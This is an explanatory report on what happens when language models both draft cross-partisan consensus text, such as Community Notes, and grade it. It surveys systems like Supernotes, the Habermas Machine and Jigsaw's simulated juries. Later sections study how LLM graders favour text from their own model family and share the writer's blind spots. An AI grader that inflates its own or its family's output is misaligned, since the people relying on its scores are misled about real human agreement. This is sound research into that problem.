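# Circularity when language models both write and grade cross-group consensus

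## What does it mean for one model to write and grade agreement across groups?

Large language models now draft statements and fact-checks for readers who usually disagree. They also estimate, before anyone has read a draft, whether those readers will approve of it. In this report, the writer is the model that produces the text, and a grader is any model that scores or filters it. The two can be the same model under different prompts, so a high score may show only that the model rates its own text highly.

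Suppose a post claims that a new state law abolishes early voting. A model drafts a note saying that the law shortens early voting from 17 days to 10, with a link to the bill. The model's operator then prompts the same model twice more, once to answer as a Democrat and once as a Republican, and asks each time whether the note is helpful. Both answers are "helpful", so the operator records the note as having support from both parties, though no Democrat or Republican has seen it. Suppose also that the link leads to the bill as introduced, and that the legislature later amended it to 12 days. A model that missed the amendment while writing may well miss it twice more while grading, whereas a county clerk of either party would probably catch the error.

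### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging means ranking text by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another, not by total approval. Ovadya (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, uses the word more broadly, for any system that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, including group discussions with a human facilitator. The narrower sense has a precise form in Community Notes, the programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach notes to misleading posts and other users rate the notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the programme still went by that name. It predicts each rating as

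predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where u stands for a rater, n for a note, and a rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the global intercept, the general readiness of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's intercept: how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- f_u is the rater's factor, a number for the rater's viewpoint.
- f_n is the note's factor, a number for the viewpoint to which the note appeals. The product f_u · f_n raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they differ.
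- i_n is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm estimates all of these numbers together from the ratings, without being told how anyone votes, and chooses values that keep the squared prediction errors small. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it rebuilds a huge table of raters and notes from a few numbers per row and column. On X, left-leaning raters get negative factors and right-leaning raters get positive ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) follows the platform's convention of treating raters below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right and everyone in between as neutral.

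A note's intercept is its bridging score, the part of its ratings that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks, to become Currently Rated Helpful. X shows notes with this status to all users. About 9% of notes reach it.

A small example shows what each term contributes. Two left-leaning raters have factor −1 and two right-leaning raters have factor +1. All four are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2. One note pleases only the left, while both sides find a second note fairly good.

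| Note | Left raters | Right raters | Average of all four | Factor f_n | Intercept i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Broadly liked note | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

For the one-sided note, the formula gives left-leaning raters 0.2 + 0.30 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 and right-leaning raters 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.5 = 0, which matches their votes. For the other note, it gives everyone 0.75. The left-leaning pair prefer the one-sided note, by 1 to 0.75, but it has the lower intercept.

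With two raters on each side, a plain average would put the notes in the same order as their intercepts. That can change when one side has more raters. If eight more left-leaning raters call the one-sided note helpful, its average rises to 0.83, above the other note's 0.75. Its intercept stays at 0.30, because the same factor and intercept still predict all twelve ratings perfectly.

If nobody on the right has rated the note yet, the data don't determine how much of the left's approval belongs to the intercept and how much to the factor, since any pair of values with i_n − f_n = 0.8 fits. The algorithm chooses between these pairs by penalising large values. It adds to its squared errors 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining the two ratings through the factor therefore adds a smaller penalty, and the note in the example ends up with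 a factor of about −0.66 and an intercept of only about 0.13. Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties so that a note can reach a high intercept only with helpful ratings from raters of differing viewpoints. Laprevotte points out that, as an odd consequence, one more favourable rating from the note's own side can lower its intercept.

The penalty also makes the score depend on the number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it now acts like roughly nine extra ratings of zero, so a note with k ratings has the intercept r̄ · k / (k + 8.97), where r̄ is the average rating left after subtracting the other terms. The broadly liked note, with r̄ = 0.55, would score 0.17 with four ratings and would need 24 ratings with the same average to pass 0.40. The one-sided note could never pass 0.40, because its r̄ is 0.30.

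There is evidence that the intercept identifies notes people find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users outside the programme in December 2021. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, such as a supermajority vote, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives each rater and note two factors instead of one, and it is still the intercept that separates published notes from rejected ones. These findings all concern ratings by people, but the same arithmetic can be applied just as easily to a table of ratings filled in by a model.

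### Two ways to build a simulated rater

A simulated rater is a model's prediction of how a particular person, or a person with a given viewpoint, would rate a text. A simulated jury combines several of these predictions into one score.

The easy method is to prompt a general-purpose model with a persona. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) gave six small open models a one-line persona, either a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user, and asked how likely they were to endorse a message on a scale from 1 to 5. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses longer personas, though each is still a party stereotype in two sentences. The Democrat believes in social justice, environmental protection and government programmes for the disadvantaged, and the Republican believes in individual liberty,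 free markets and limited government.

Persona prompts do change the scores. On tweets about the war in Ukraine that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, Antelmi and colleagues estimated an average endorsement of 2.41 for the left-leaning persona and 3.43 for the right-leaning one. On tweets without these techniques, the averages were nearly the same, at 3.36 and 3.43. Persona prompts can therefore produce disagreement on heated text but almost none on calm text, which includes corrections written in a neutral tone. These scores don't show whether real left- and right-leaning readers would agree about such a correction. Antelmi and colleagues regard their results as a complication for using models in place of human political judgment.

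The other method is to train a predictor on real rating histories. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to predict how different types of users would rate a note. The system would then compute the intercept i_n implied by those predicted ratings and use it as the reward for training a writer. Supernotes, a system that merges several proposed notes into one, already uses such a predictor.

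A person's past choices can contain information that a party label leaves out. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models fine-tuned on those choices predicted unseen ones better than a rule that assumed people always side with their own camp's candidate, and a one-line persona contains little more information than that rule.

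Some designs also mix the two approaches by giving a prompted model facts about a real person. Gudiño-Rosero connected models to the legislative records of individual Swiss lawmakers and had the resulting agents deliberate within their parties. But starting with details about individuals does not guarantee realistic agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rebuilt 100 human discussion groups out of model agents, giving each agent the answer that one human participant had held before the discussion. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people had, by 34 percentage points with models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Some of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was about as large when Shao matched the groups for participation. The task was a logic puzzle,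 so the figures may not carry over to political disputes, but they give a reason to doubt agreement among agents that merely began from different human opinions.

### What writer and grader may share

In the early-voting case, the writer and grader are the same model with different prompts. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, so whatever the model has absorbed about the bill, right or wrong, is available in both roles. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also lists looser ties. One model may inherit from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output. Or the two may belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. Replacing the large version of a model with the small one changes the weights but not the family.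 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater when they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap is also greater among more accurate models, so better models may not be better checks on one another.

Models from unrelated developers can make the same mistake because their training data overlaps. If most news coverage of the early-voting law appeared before the amendment, models from rival companies may all have learned the old figure of 10 days.

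A shared text embedding can also tie the grader to the writer, and this tie is easier to overlook. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a passage, and a trained predictor may receive notes only in this form. Two notes that differ in a single figure can have almost identical embeddings, and the predictor will then give them almost identical scores. If the operator has also used that embedding to choose among the writer's drafts, neither the choice nor the grade will reflect such differences.

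Finally, the writer and grader can share a written rubric, the list of criteria for a good note. If the rubric requires a neutral tone and an official source but not a current one, neither model is instructed to consider whether the source is out of date, regardless of who made the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge using the same rubrics and found that their errors coincided. The cause could be literal reading of the rubrics, unstated conventions among the human raters, or similar training, and the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the grader while keeping the rubric may therefore change less than it seems to.

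### Three arrangements

How much these ties matter depends on where people come into the process. In a closed loop, models write and grade the text, and no new human judgment enters before someone uses the result. The early-voting note is the clearest example because a prompt creates the personas, and only those personas approve the note.

A loop draws on more human judgment when its grader learned from past ratings by people on both sides, because the grader has picked up regularities in what they liked. The loop is still closed for a new note, since nobody has read it. Perhaps the grader has learned that people of all views like a short note with a link to an official page. It could then favor the early-voting note, which is short and has such a link, although past ratings contain no judgment on this bill. Past ratings may also be a poor guide to a new style of writing. Li, De and colleagues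 similarly point out that the bridging algorithm's settings suit the peculiarities of notes written by people and might need adjusting for large numbers of polished notes from models.

In the remaining arrangement, people rate the loop's output before anyone uses it. Li, De and colleagues argue for this arrangement, in which models may write but only human raters decide what appears. X works this way. Grok models draft notes and other models screen them, but human ratings decide which notes the public sees, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A grader's mistake has milder consequences here. People can still reject a bad draft that the grader passes, though rating it takes time. But if the grader throws out a good draft, no rater sees it and the mistake stays hidden.

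### Why the errors must be independent

In both loops without new human ratings, the grader's score is a proxy score, meaning that it stands in for the human approval it is supposed to predict. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. *GitSearch* (2026) compared a judge built on GPT-5.2 with human helpfulness ratings on 300 notes and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.449, which was good enough for diagnosis but not for the main conclusions, which rest on human evaluation. Which errors the grader makes matters more in a loop, because its approval is evidence of human agreement only to the extent that those errors are independent of the writer's.

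Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts contain a fault readers would object to, and that the grader passes every sound draft. If it catches 16 of the 20 faulty drafts, 84 drafts pass and 4 of them are faulty, just under 5%. If the grader instead shares the writer's blind spots and catches only 2, 98 drafts pass and 18 of them are faulty. That is about 18%, barely lower than the 20% before grading. Both graders might do equally well on notes written by people, who make different kinds of mistakes, so a good record on human-written notes is weak support for using a grader on its own model's output.

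Adding simulated raters helps only if their errors differ from those of the existing raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this with a formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if they had been independent. The items were not political notes, and φ for a Democrat and a Republican persona on one model could be higher or lower. If φ were 0.8, the pair would be equivalent to 1.1 votes.

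The bridging formula doesn't protect against errors that all the simulated raters share, either. It separates out only errors that differ between the sides. If the left-leaning simulated raters are too generous and the right-leaning ones are too harsh by the same amount, the difference goes into the note's factor and the intercept doesn't change. An error common to all of them goes into the intercept. Suppose people on each side would rate a note 0 and 0.5. With the values from the earlier example, its intercept is 0.05, far below the threshold. If every simulated rater misses the same fault and scores the note half a point too high, the ratings become 0.5 and 1 on each side. The factor is still 0, but the intercept rises to 0.55, the same as for the note that both sides really did find fairly good.

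## How do existing systems combine a model writer with simulated raters?

These systems involve people at different steps. In the earliest ones, the people whose agreement a model predicts also write the opinions it starts from and rate the statements it produces. Later systems drop some of these steps, and in one from 2026, no person rates the output.

### Statements that the participants rate themselves

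*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system, in which DeepMind trained a language model to write one statement that a small group could accept. Four or five people in the UK each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used the question and paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and the system showed the group the candidate with the best combined prediction. The group members then rated that statement on a seven-point scale.

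The writer and the grader both started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Chinchilla also wrote most of the debate questions, by imitating 152 that the researchers had written by hand. The later training, however, used data from 1,524 people. The researchers fine-tuned the writer on statements that participants rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality on average. For the grader, they turned each participant's ratings of six statements into pairs. They then trained the model to predict which statement in a pair the participant preferred, given a paragraph the participant had written. A model trained in this way is called a reward model, and this one is personalised because its prediction depends on one person's opinion.

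To combine the predictions, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W_α = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α determines how much weight the least satisfied people get. With α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1 it is defined by its limit, the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose the grader predicts ratings of 7, 7 and 1 for one statement and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first, more divisive statement has the higher average (5 against 4.67), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.64 against 3.66) and the higher minimum (4 against 1).

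The main version of the system used α = 0, so it ranked statements by total approval rather than by bridging. This choice seems to have mattered little, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference across values of α in either the average agreement or the agreement of the strongest dissenter.

Participants' ratings showed that selection by simulated raters increased agreement, but less than training the writer on text that people had rated highly. When the researchers left out the selection step and showed people a single draft from the same fine-tuned writer, agreement was an estimated 0.12 lower on the scale of their regression model. Fine-tuning the writer raised agreement by 0.40 on that scale, compared with prompting Chinchilla with a few examples.

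A grader might also learn what people like in general and not account for the views of the particular group. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues left some participants' paragraphs out of the system's input without telling them. These participants agreed with the resulting statements less than the others, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The system had evidently used the particular opinions it received. In 40.8% of cases where a question divided a group, the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

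The groups rated the finished statements, so a fault that both Chinchilla models missed could still lower the ratings if participants noticed it. Participants might well overlook a factual error, however, and Bakker and colleagues warn that they did not train the writer for accuracy.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, which also pairs a fine-tuned writer with a personalised reward model but combines the predictions differently. As Fish, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Generative Social Choice*, it aggregates rankings of the candidate statements with Markus Schulze's voting rule, which compares them pair by pair. The participants then judge and criticise the winning statement themselves, and the system revises it in response. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

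Using rankings helps when the grader scores every candidate too high. If it overrates them all by one point, each person's predicted ranking stays the same, and so does the winner. A system that publishes whatever scores above a fixed threshold could publish candidates that should have fallen below it. Neither method helps if the grader overrates one particular candidate because it failed to detect a fault in it.

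Keeping participants in the process takes time and money. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their participants. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describes a tension between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality, and discusses whether systems like the Habermas Machine can ease it. A model that predicts what people would say makes broad participation cheaper, but people take part less as the model answers more questions for them.

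### One prompted model for both tasks

Fish and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, did without a trained grader. They set out to summarise the opinions of a large group in a short list of statements, each speaking for an equal share of the people. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. In generative social choice, the options are all the statements that a model could write, and the voting procedure explores them through two kinds of query:

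- A discriminative query predicts how one participant would rate one statement.
- A generative query takes a set of participants and a number r, and looks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

With 100 participants and five statements, the procedure first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the list, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that, if both queries always return the right answer, the 100 people can be divided evenly among the five statements so that no group of 20 or more is overlooked. A group is overlooked if all its members would rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level and all of them rate their assigned statement below it.

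In practice, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered both kinds of query. For predictions, the prompt contained a participant's answers to open survey questions, ratings of example statements and reasons for those ratings. GPT-4o then predicted the participant's next rating on a scale from 0 to 6. Writing statements took more steps because GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree with one another. The researchers had it summarise each participant's views and rate how well 50 features fitted each person. A clustering algorithm used these ratings to form groups, so GPT-4o also influenced which people counted as like-minded. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group.

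The grader, GPT-4o, predicted ratings well in a pilot survey on abortion policy. Each of 100 participants rated five example statements, and the researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Since GPT-4o had also written the five statements, this is direct evidence about a grader judging its own model's text. But the statements were fixed examples, whereas the full procedure selects statements for its list because GPT-4o predicts high ratings for them.

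Fish and colleagues also checked the full procedure with people. They showed the five final statements to 100 new participants and assigned each person to one. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is strong evidence that the list reflected the range of opinion, but not evidence of bridging, because each statement had to satisfy only a fifth of the participants, and on abortion the five could contradict one another. A search for common ground would set r to the size of the whole group, to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

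Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) again used GPT-4o both to write statements and to predict ratings in a later version, *Generative Social Choice*. Their program, PROSE, requires less from the people it represents than the earlier version did. It needs only text they have written and a target length for the list of statements. They ran it on drug reviews and on a discussion from Polis, a platform where users post statements and vote on one another's. For the drug reviews, the grader has to infer how each reviewer would rate a statement from the review alone, without any example ratings.

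Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the assumption of perfect predictions with a limit β on the error. If every prediction is within β of the true rating, the list is still approximately fair, though the guarantee weakens as β grows. The limit must hold for every person and every statement, so a low average error is not enough. If GPT-4o misses a fault and predicts a 6 where a reader would give a 1, β must be at least 5, which makes the guarantee very weak on a seven-point scale.

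### Supernotes and its simulated jury

Supernotes similarly separates writing from grading for Community Notes, but its grader was trained on far more human ratings. Most notes never become Helpful. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, suspected that many of these notes were one-sided or incomplete, and that merging notes could fix this.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is the writer. It receives the post and some of the proposed notes, along with users' ratings and descriptive tags for those notes, and has to write a neutral summary that people of diverse opinions would accept. The system varies which notes it includes and their order to produce 100 candidate summaries for each post.

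The grader consists of a rating predictor and a formula for combining its predictions. The predictor is a neural network that takes as input 512 numbers representing the post, 512 representing the note, and the rater's factor and intercept from the Community Notes algorithm. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model produces the numbers for the post and note. De and colleagues trained the network on data from 2.1 million human ratings to estimate how likely each rater is to call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They tested it on the most recent ratings, where it reached an AUC of 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation of the categories.

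To score a candidate, the system draws a random set of Community Notes raters, predicts a rating for each, and calculates the intercept that best fits these ratings. The candidate with the highest intercept becomes the Supernote. De and colleagues found that the method of turning predicted probabilities into ratings strongly affects the score. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of calling a note helpful, a 20% chance of calling it somewhat helpful and a 20% chance of calling it not helpful. If the system always takes the most likely answer, the raters are unanimous and the average rating is 1. If it draws each answer at random with these probabilities, the average is about 0.7. On existing notes, random draws reduced the average error of the final score from 0.16 to 0.09.

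De and colleagues also tested whole juries on 2,000 existing notes. On 70% of the posts, the note with the highest simulated score was also the one real raters had ranked first, 1.94 times the rate expected from guessing. The figure was 76% for posts with two notes and 49% for posts with more than three. Picking a Supernote is probably harder, because the 100 candidates come from one model and often repeat the same material, so their embeddings may be almost identical.

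De and colleagues also used the simulated jury to choose a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They ran each option on a sample of posts and kept the one whose winning candidates had the highest simulated scores and broke the fewest rules. The jury therefore helped select both the prompt and the text of a Supernote before a person read it.

Supernotes comes closest to having a model grade itself when it applies those rules. GPT-4o-mini checks, in separate prompts, whether a candidate is neutral and free of speculation. It rejected fewer than 2% of its own drafts for being argumentative or unclear. De and colleagues think this is because the writing prompt already contained the rules. That is plausible, but the rate would also be low if GPT-4o-mini failed to notice when its drafts broke them. An ordinary program checks length and links. It rejected 8% of candidates for invalid links, a few of which GPT-4o-mini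 had made up.

### What people thought of the Supernotes

De and colleagues recruited 42 people in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 12 of 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Supernotes had an average helpfulness score of 0.76 and existing notes 0.58, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. Participants also rated the Supernotes higher for sources, clarity, coverage, context and lack of bias.

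Merging several notes could account for much of this lead, even without a jury. To separate the two effects, a second experiment compared each Supernote with a randomly chosen candidate from the same writer. Across 40 posts, the 20 participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The rate was 59.1% when both texts drew on the same existing notes (confidence interval 50% to 68%). The jury seems to pick better candidates, but the evidence that it picks better wording of the same material is weaker. Both experiments pooled the choices of left- and right-leaning participants, so a win rate alone doesn't show that both sides preferred the Supernote.

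The bridging score is the better measure of agreement across sides. De and colleagues had participants rate ten polarising notes on US politics, estimated each participant's factor and intercept from those ratings, and then calculated intercepts for the new notes. Supernotes did better on this measure too, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.24 for existing notes.

Yet the participants' average score of 0.32 is below the 0.40 that a note needs to become Helpful. Posts entered the experiment only if their Supernotes had simulated scores above 0.40, so the average simulated score was at least 0.08 higher than the average from participants. One possible reason is that the predicted scores were too high. The predictor learned from notes on X and may score GPT-4o-mini's smoother prose too highly. Choosing the best of 100 candidates also tends to favour those whose scores are too high by chance.

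The small number of ratings is another possible reason, and may be an important one. The experiment produced 1,008 ratings for 200 notes, or about five each. If the penalty on notes with few ratings was as strong as Laprevotte calculates, a note with five would score only 0.36 even with r̄ = 1. There is a hint of this effect in the published averages, where supernotes and existing notes differed by 0.18 in average rating but by only 0.08 in intercept. The same people rated both notes on a post, so their leniency cancels out of the difference. Both sides were about equally represented, so the factors should largely cancel too. A penalty that shrinks all the scores by a little more than half would then explain why the intercepts differed by less. A simulated jury can have many more than five members, and its scores would then shrink much less.

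The participants also differed from the raters whom the jury imitated. They were paid and had to judge the notes they were given, whereas users of X volunteer and choose what to rate. The algorithm adjusts for raters' leniency, so a stricter or more lenient group need not change the intercept, but the algorithm had only a limited number of ratings to estimate that leniency. The gap of 0.08 is therefore consistent with an over-generous jury, but we can't tell from it how generous the jury was. A fairer test would simulate the same 42 people, give each note equal numbers of real and simulated ratings, and compare the two scores.

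The human evidence is also limited because De and colleagues tested a Supernote only if its simulated score was higher than that of the best existing note. Participants never saw the posts where the Supernote failed this requirement, so the 75.2% applies only to Supernotes that met it. De and colleagues envisage that, in regular use, the system would display a Supernote if it determined that the Supernote was more helpful than the existing notes. Unless people rated the Supernote first, the process would then end as a closed loop, even though it began with human notes and millions of human ratings.

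### Simulated juries before a poll

Google's Jigsaw unit uses simulated juries at an earlier stage, to decide which statements are worth putting to people. It has released programs for analysing open-ended survey answers. Gemini, Google's family of language models, sorts the answers into topics, extracts quotations, and writes propositions that participants might support. A simulated jury then predicts from each participant's answers whether they would agree with each proposition, and the program ranks the propositions using these predictions. In Jigsaw's instructions, Gemini also simulates the jury, so the writer and the jury belong to the same model family.

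An option in the ranking program refers to "PAV selection", which presumably means proportional approval voting. This method chooses a set of statements so that a sizeable minority gets some it approves of. The aim would then be a representative set, as in generative social choice, and not only a single statement with support from all sides. The instructions also recommend keeping a step in which the model checks its own sorting for accuracy, so Gemini both performs and grades this task as well.

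Jigsaw describes the top-ranked propositions as "likely to receive broad agreement" and suggests using them in later validation polls. These polls matter because Jigsaw's instructions contain no accuracy figures for the jury. However, the polls would cover only propositions the jury had ranked highly.

Jigsaw used AI for opinion research in We the People, a project with the Napolitan Institute, an American polling organisation. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, more than 2,500 Americans answered questions in their own words and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from the answers. This produced 27 statements about freedom and equality. Most of them had over 80% agreement among participants, according to the project's website, as quoted in Power 107's news report *AI polling*.

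These human votes are evidence of real agreement, but neither account mentions a simulated jury, so we can't use them to judge how accurate Jigsaw's juries are. Human votes also can't stop a writer from raising agreement by avoiding anything that people disagree about, and both real and simulated raters may reward it for doing so. For example, one of the statements was that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. At the public launch, an audience member called such claims general and "feel-good", and asked how the same people would line up on gun control or immigration.

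### Lawmaker agents without lawmakers

The only human input to the system that Gudiño-Rosero built from Swiss parliamentary records is what people said and did in the past. Each simulated rater is an agent that represents one lawmaker. The writer merges the positions of a party's lawmakers into one statement, which is meant to bridge factions within the party. The table compares this system with the others.

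| System | Writer | Grader | What the grader uses | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 system | Fine-tuned Chinchilla | Fine-tuned Chinchilla | Ratings of earlier statements, plus each person's opinion | They write opinions and rate the results |
| Habermas Machine | Fine-tuned language model | Personalised reward model | People's preferences and written opinions | They write opinions, judge the results and criticise them |
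| Generative social choice | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Survey answers and example ratings in the prompt | They answer a survey; new people rate the final list |
| PROSE | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Existing text in the prompt | They have written the text beforehand |
| Supernotes | GPT-4o-mini | Trained predictor with OpenAI embeddings; GPT-4o-mini checks the rules | 2.1 million ratings from Community Notes | They write and rate the original notes; 62 people took part in the tests |
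| Jigsaw's programs | Gemini | Gemini | Survey answers | They answer a survey and may vote in a later poll |
| Lawmaker agents | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4o-mini | Speeches, votes and documents | Only through their past records |

The records cover 138 lawmakers from six parties between 2003 and 2023. For each lawmaker, gpt-4o-mini condenses the records into a network that links policies to votes, documents and the people affected. For each new proposal, the lawmaker's agent consults this network and writes a position, which has to match the vote the lawmaker actually cast. The writer, gpt-5.6-luna, receives all of one party's positions and produces four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

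Each agent then lists what each candidate gets right, omits and distorts, and adds a one-sentence verdict. A program compares the embedding of this verdict with those of five reference sentences, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converts the similarities into a rating between 1 and 5. The candidate with the highest average rating wins the round. The writer receives the agents' comments on the winner and produces four new candidates. The process runs for five rounds.

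Gudiño-Rosero chose gpt-4o-mini as the grader because its training data ends in October 2023, before the popular votes used in the test, so it couldn't have learned their results. This is a sensible precaution, but the grader still isn't independent of the writer because both models come from OpenAI.

To measure success, Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by voting record. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75. Coverage is the share of factions covered, regardless of their size, so a statement that covers two of four factions has a coverage of 0.5. The same agents also rated the party's official press release on each proposal. After five rounds, the generated statements had clearly higher coverage than the press release in 47 of 62 combinations of party and proposal.

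The comparison favours the generated statements because their writer received four rounds of comments from the agents that scored them in the fifth, while the press release writers received none. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that the press release writers also had other aims, such as persuading voters and presenting a united party. Higher coverage may even hide disagreements that voters would want to know about.

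The closest thing to a human check uses speeches that the lawmakers gave on the same proposals. Gudiño-Rosero had a model rate the press releases again, with a lawmaker's speeches in the prompt instead of the network of older records. If the agents represent their lawmakers well, the two sets of ratings should be similar. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.25 for the Centre party and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre party was also among the parties for which the generated statements seemed most successful, with higher coverage on 9 of 10 proposals.

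When Gudiño-Rosero repeated the main comparison with ratings based on speeches, the generated statements still came out ahead in 29 of 42 combinations. For the Liberals, they came out ahead on only 3 of 7 proposals, down from 9 of 10 in the main comparison. The speeches are evidence of what lawmakers thought about the proposals, but a model turned them into ratings, and no lawmaker rated any of the statements.

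## Do graders favour text from their own model family?

Graders often favour text from their own model family, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and some models mark their own text down. Family preference is a grader's tendency to score its own family's text higher than its quality warrants. Self-preference is the narrower case in which the grader wrote the text. Self-preference can arise in the system that Fish and colleagues built around GPT-4o, but not between Gudiño-Rosero's two OpenAI models, where the grader shares a family with the writer but is a different model.

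### Separating favouritism from a deserved high score

A grader that ranks its own text first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. This may partly reflect quality, since the eight graders together put its answers first in 69% of their rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, because its answers were the weakest, but it placed them 0.32 positions higher than the other graders did.

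The same problem affects comparisons between whole families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers from all four. They collected 9,312 judgments, and no grader saw its own text. The table shows the share of comparisons that two of the families won, counting a tie as half a win.

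| Text from | Share won with its own family's grader | Average share this grader gave the other families | Average share won with the other three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Qwen and Yi text each scored 0.076 higher with its own family's grader, based on the first and last columns of figures, which cover the same text. The gap between the first two columns is 0.160 for Qwen and about zero for Yi, largely because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with writing ability.

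This correction needs a fully crossed design, in which every grader scores every writer. If P(j, c) is the share of comparisons that grader j awards to text from family c, then

family preference of f = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over graders j from other families

Ansari and colleagues do the same with ranks, and *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does it with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. The design needs no human ratings, but it can't detect a preference that all the graders share but people don't.

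Another approach is to compare the grader with a gold judgment, meaning a verdict that stands in for the true quality of the text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the difference the DBG score:

DBG = share of wins the grader gives its own text − share of wins the gold judgment gives it

The gold judgment combines the verdicts of three models from other families. In one test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave it 50.0% and the gold judgment gave it 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score, its own figure minus the gold figure, was therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it rated itself too low. The gold judgment is imperfect, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

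Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also use other models to measure quality. They keep only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They count how often a grader picks its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtract how often it picks a given answer when it wrote neither.

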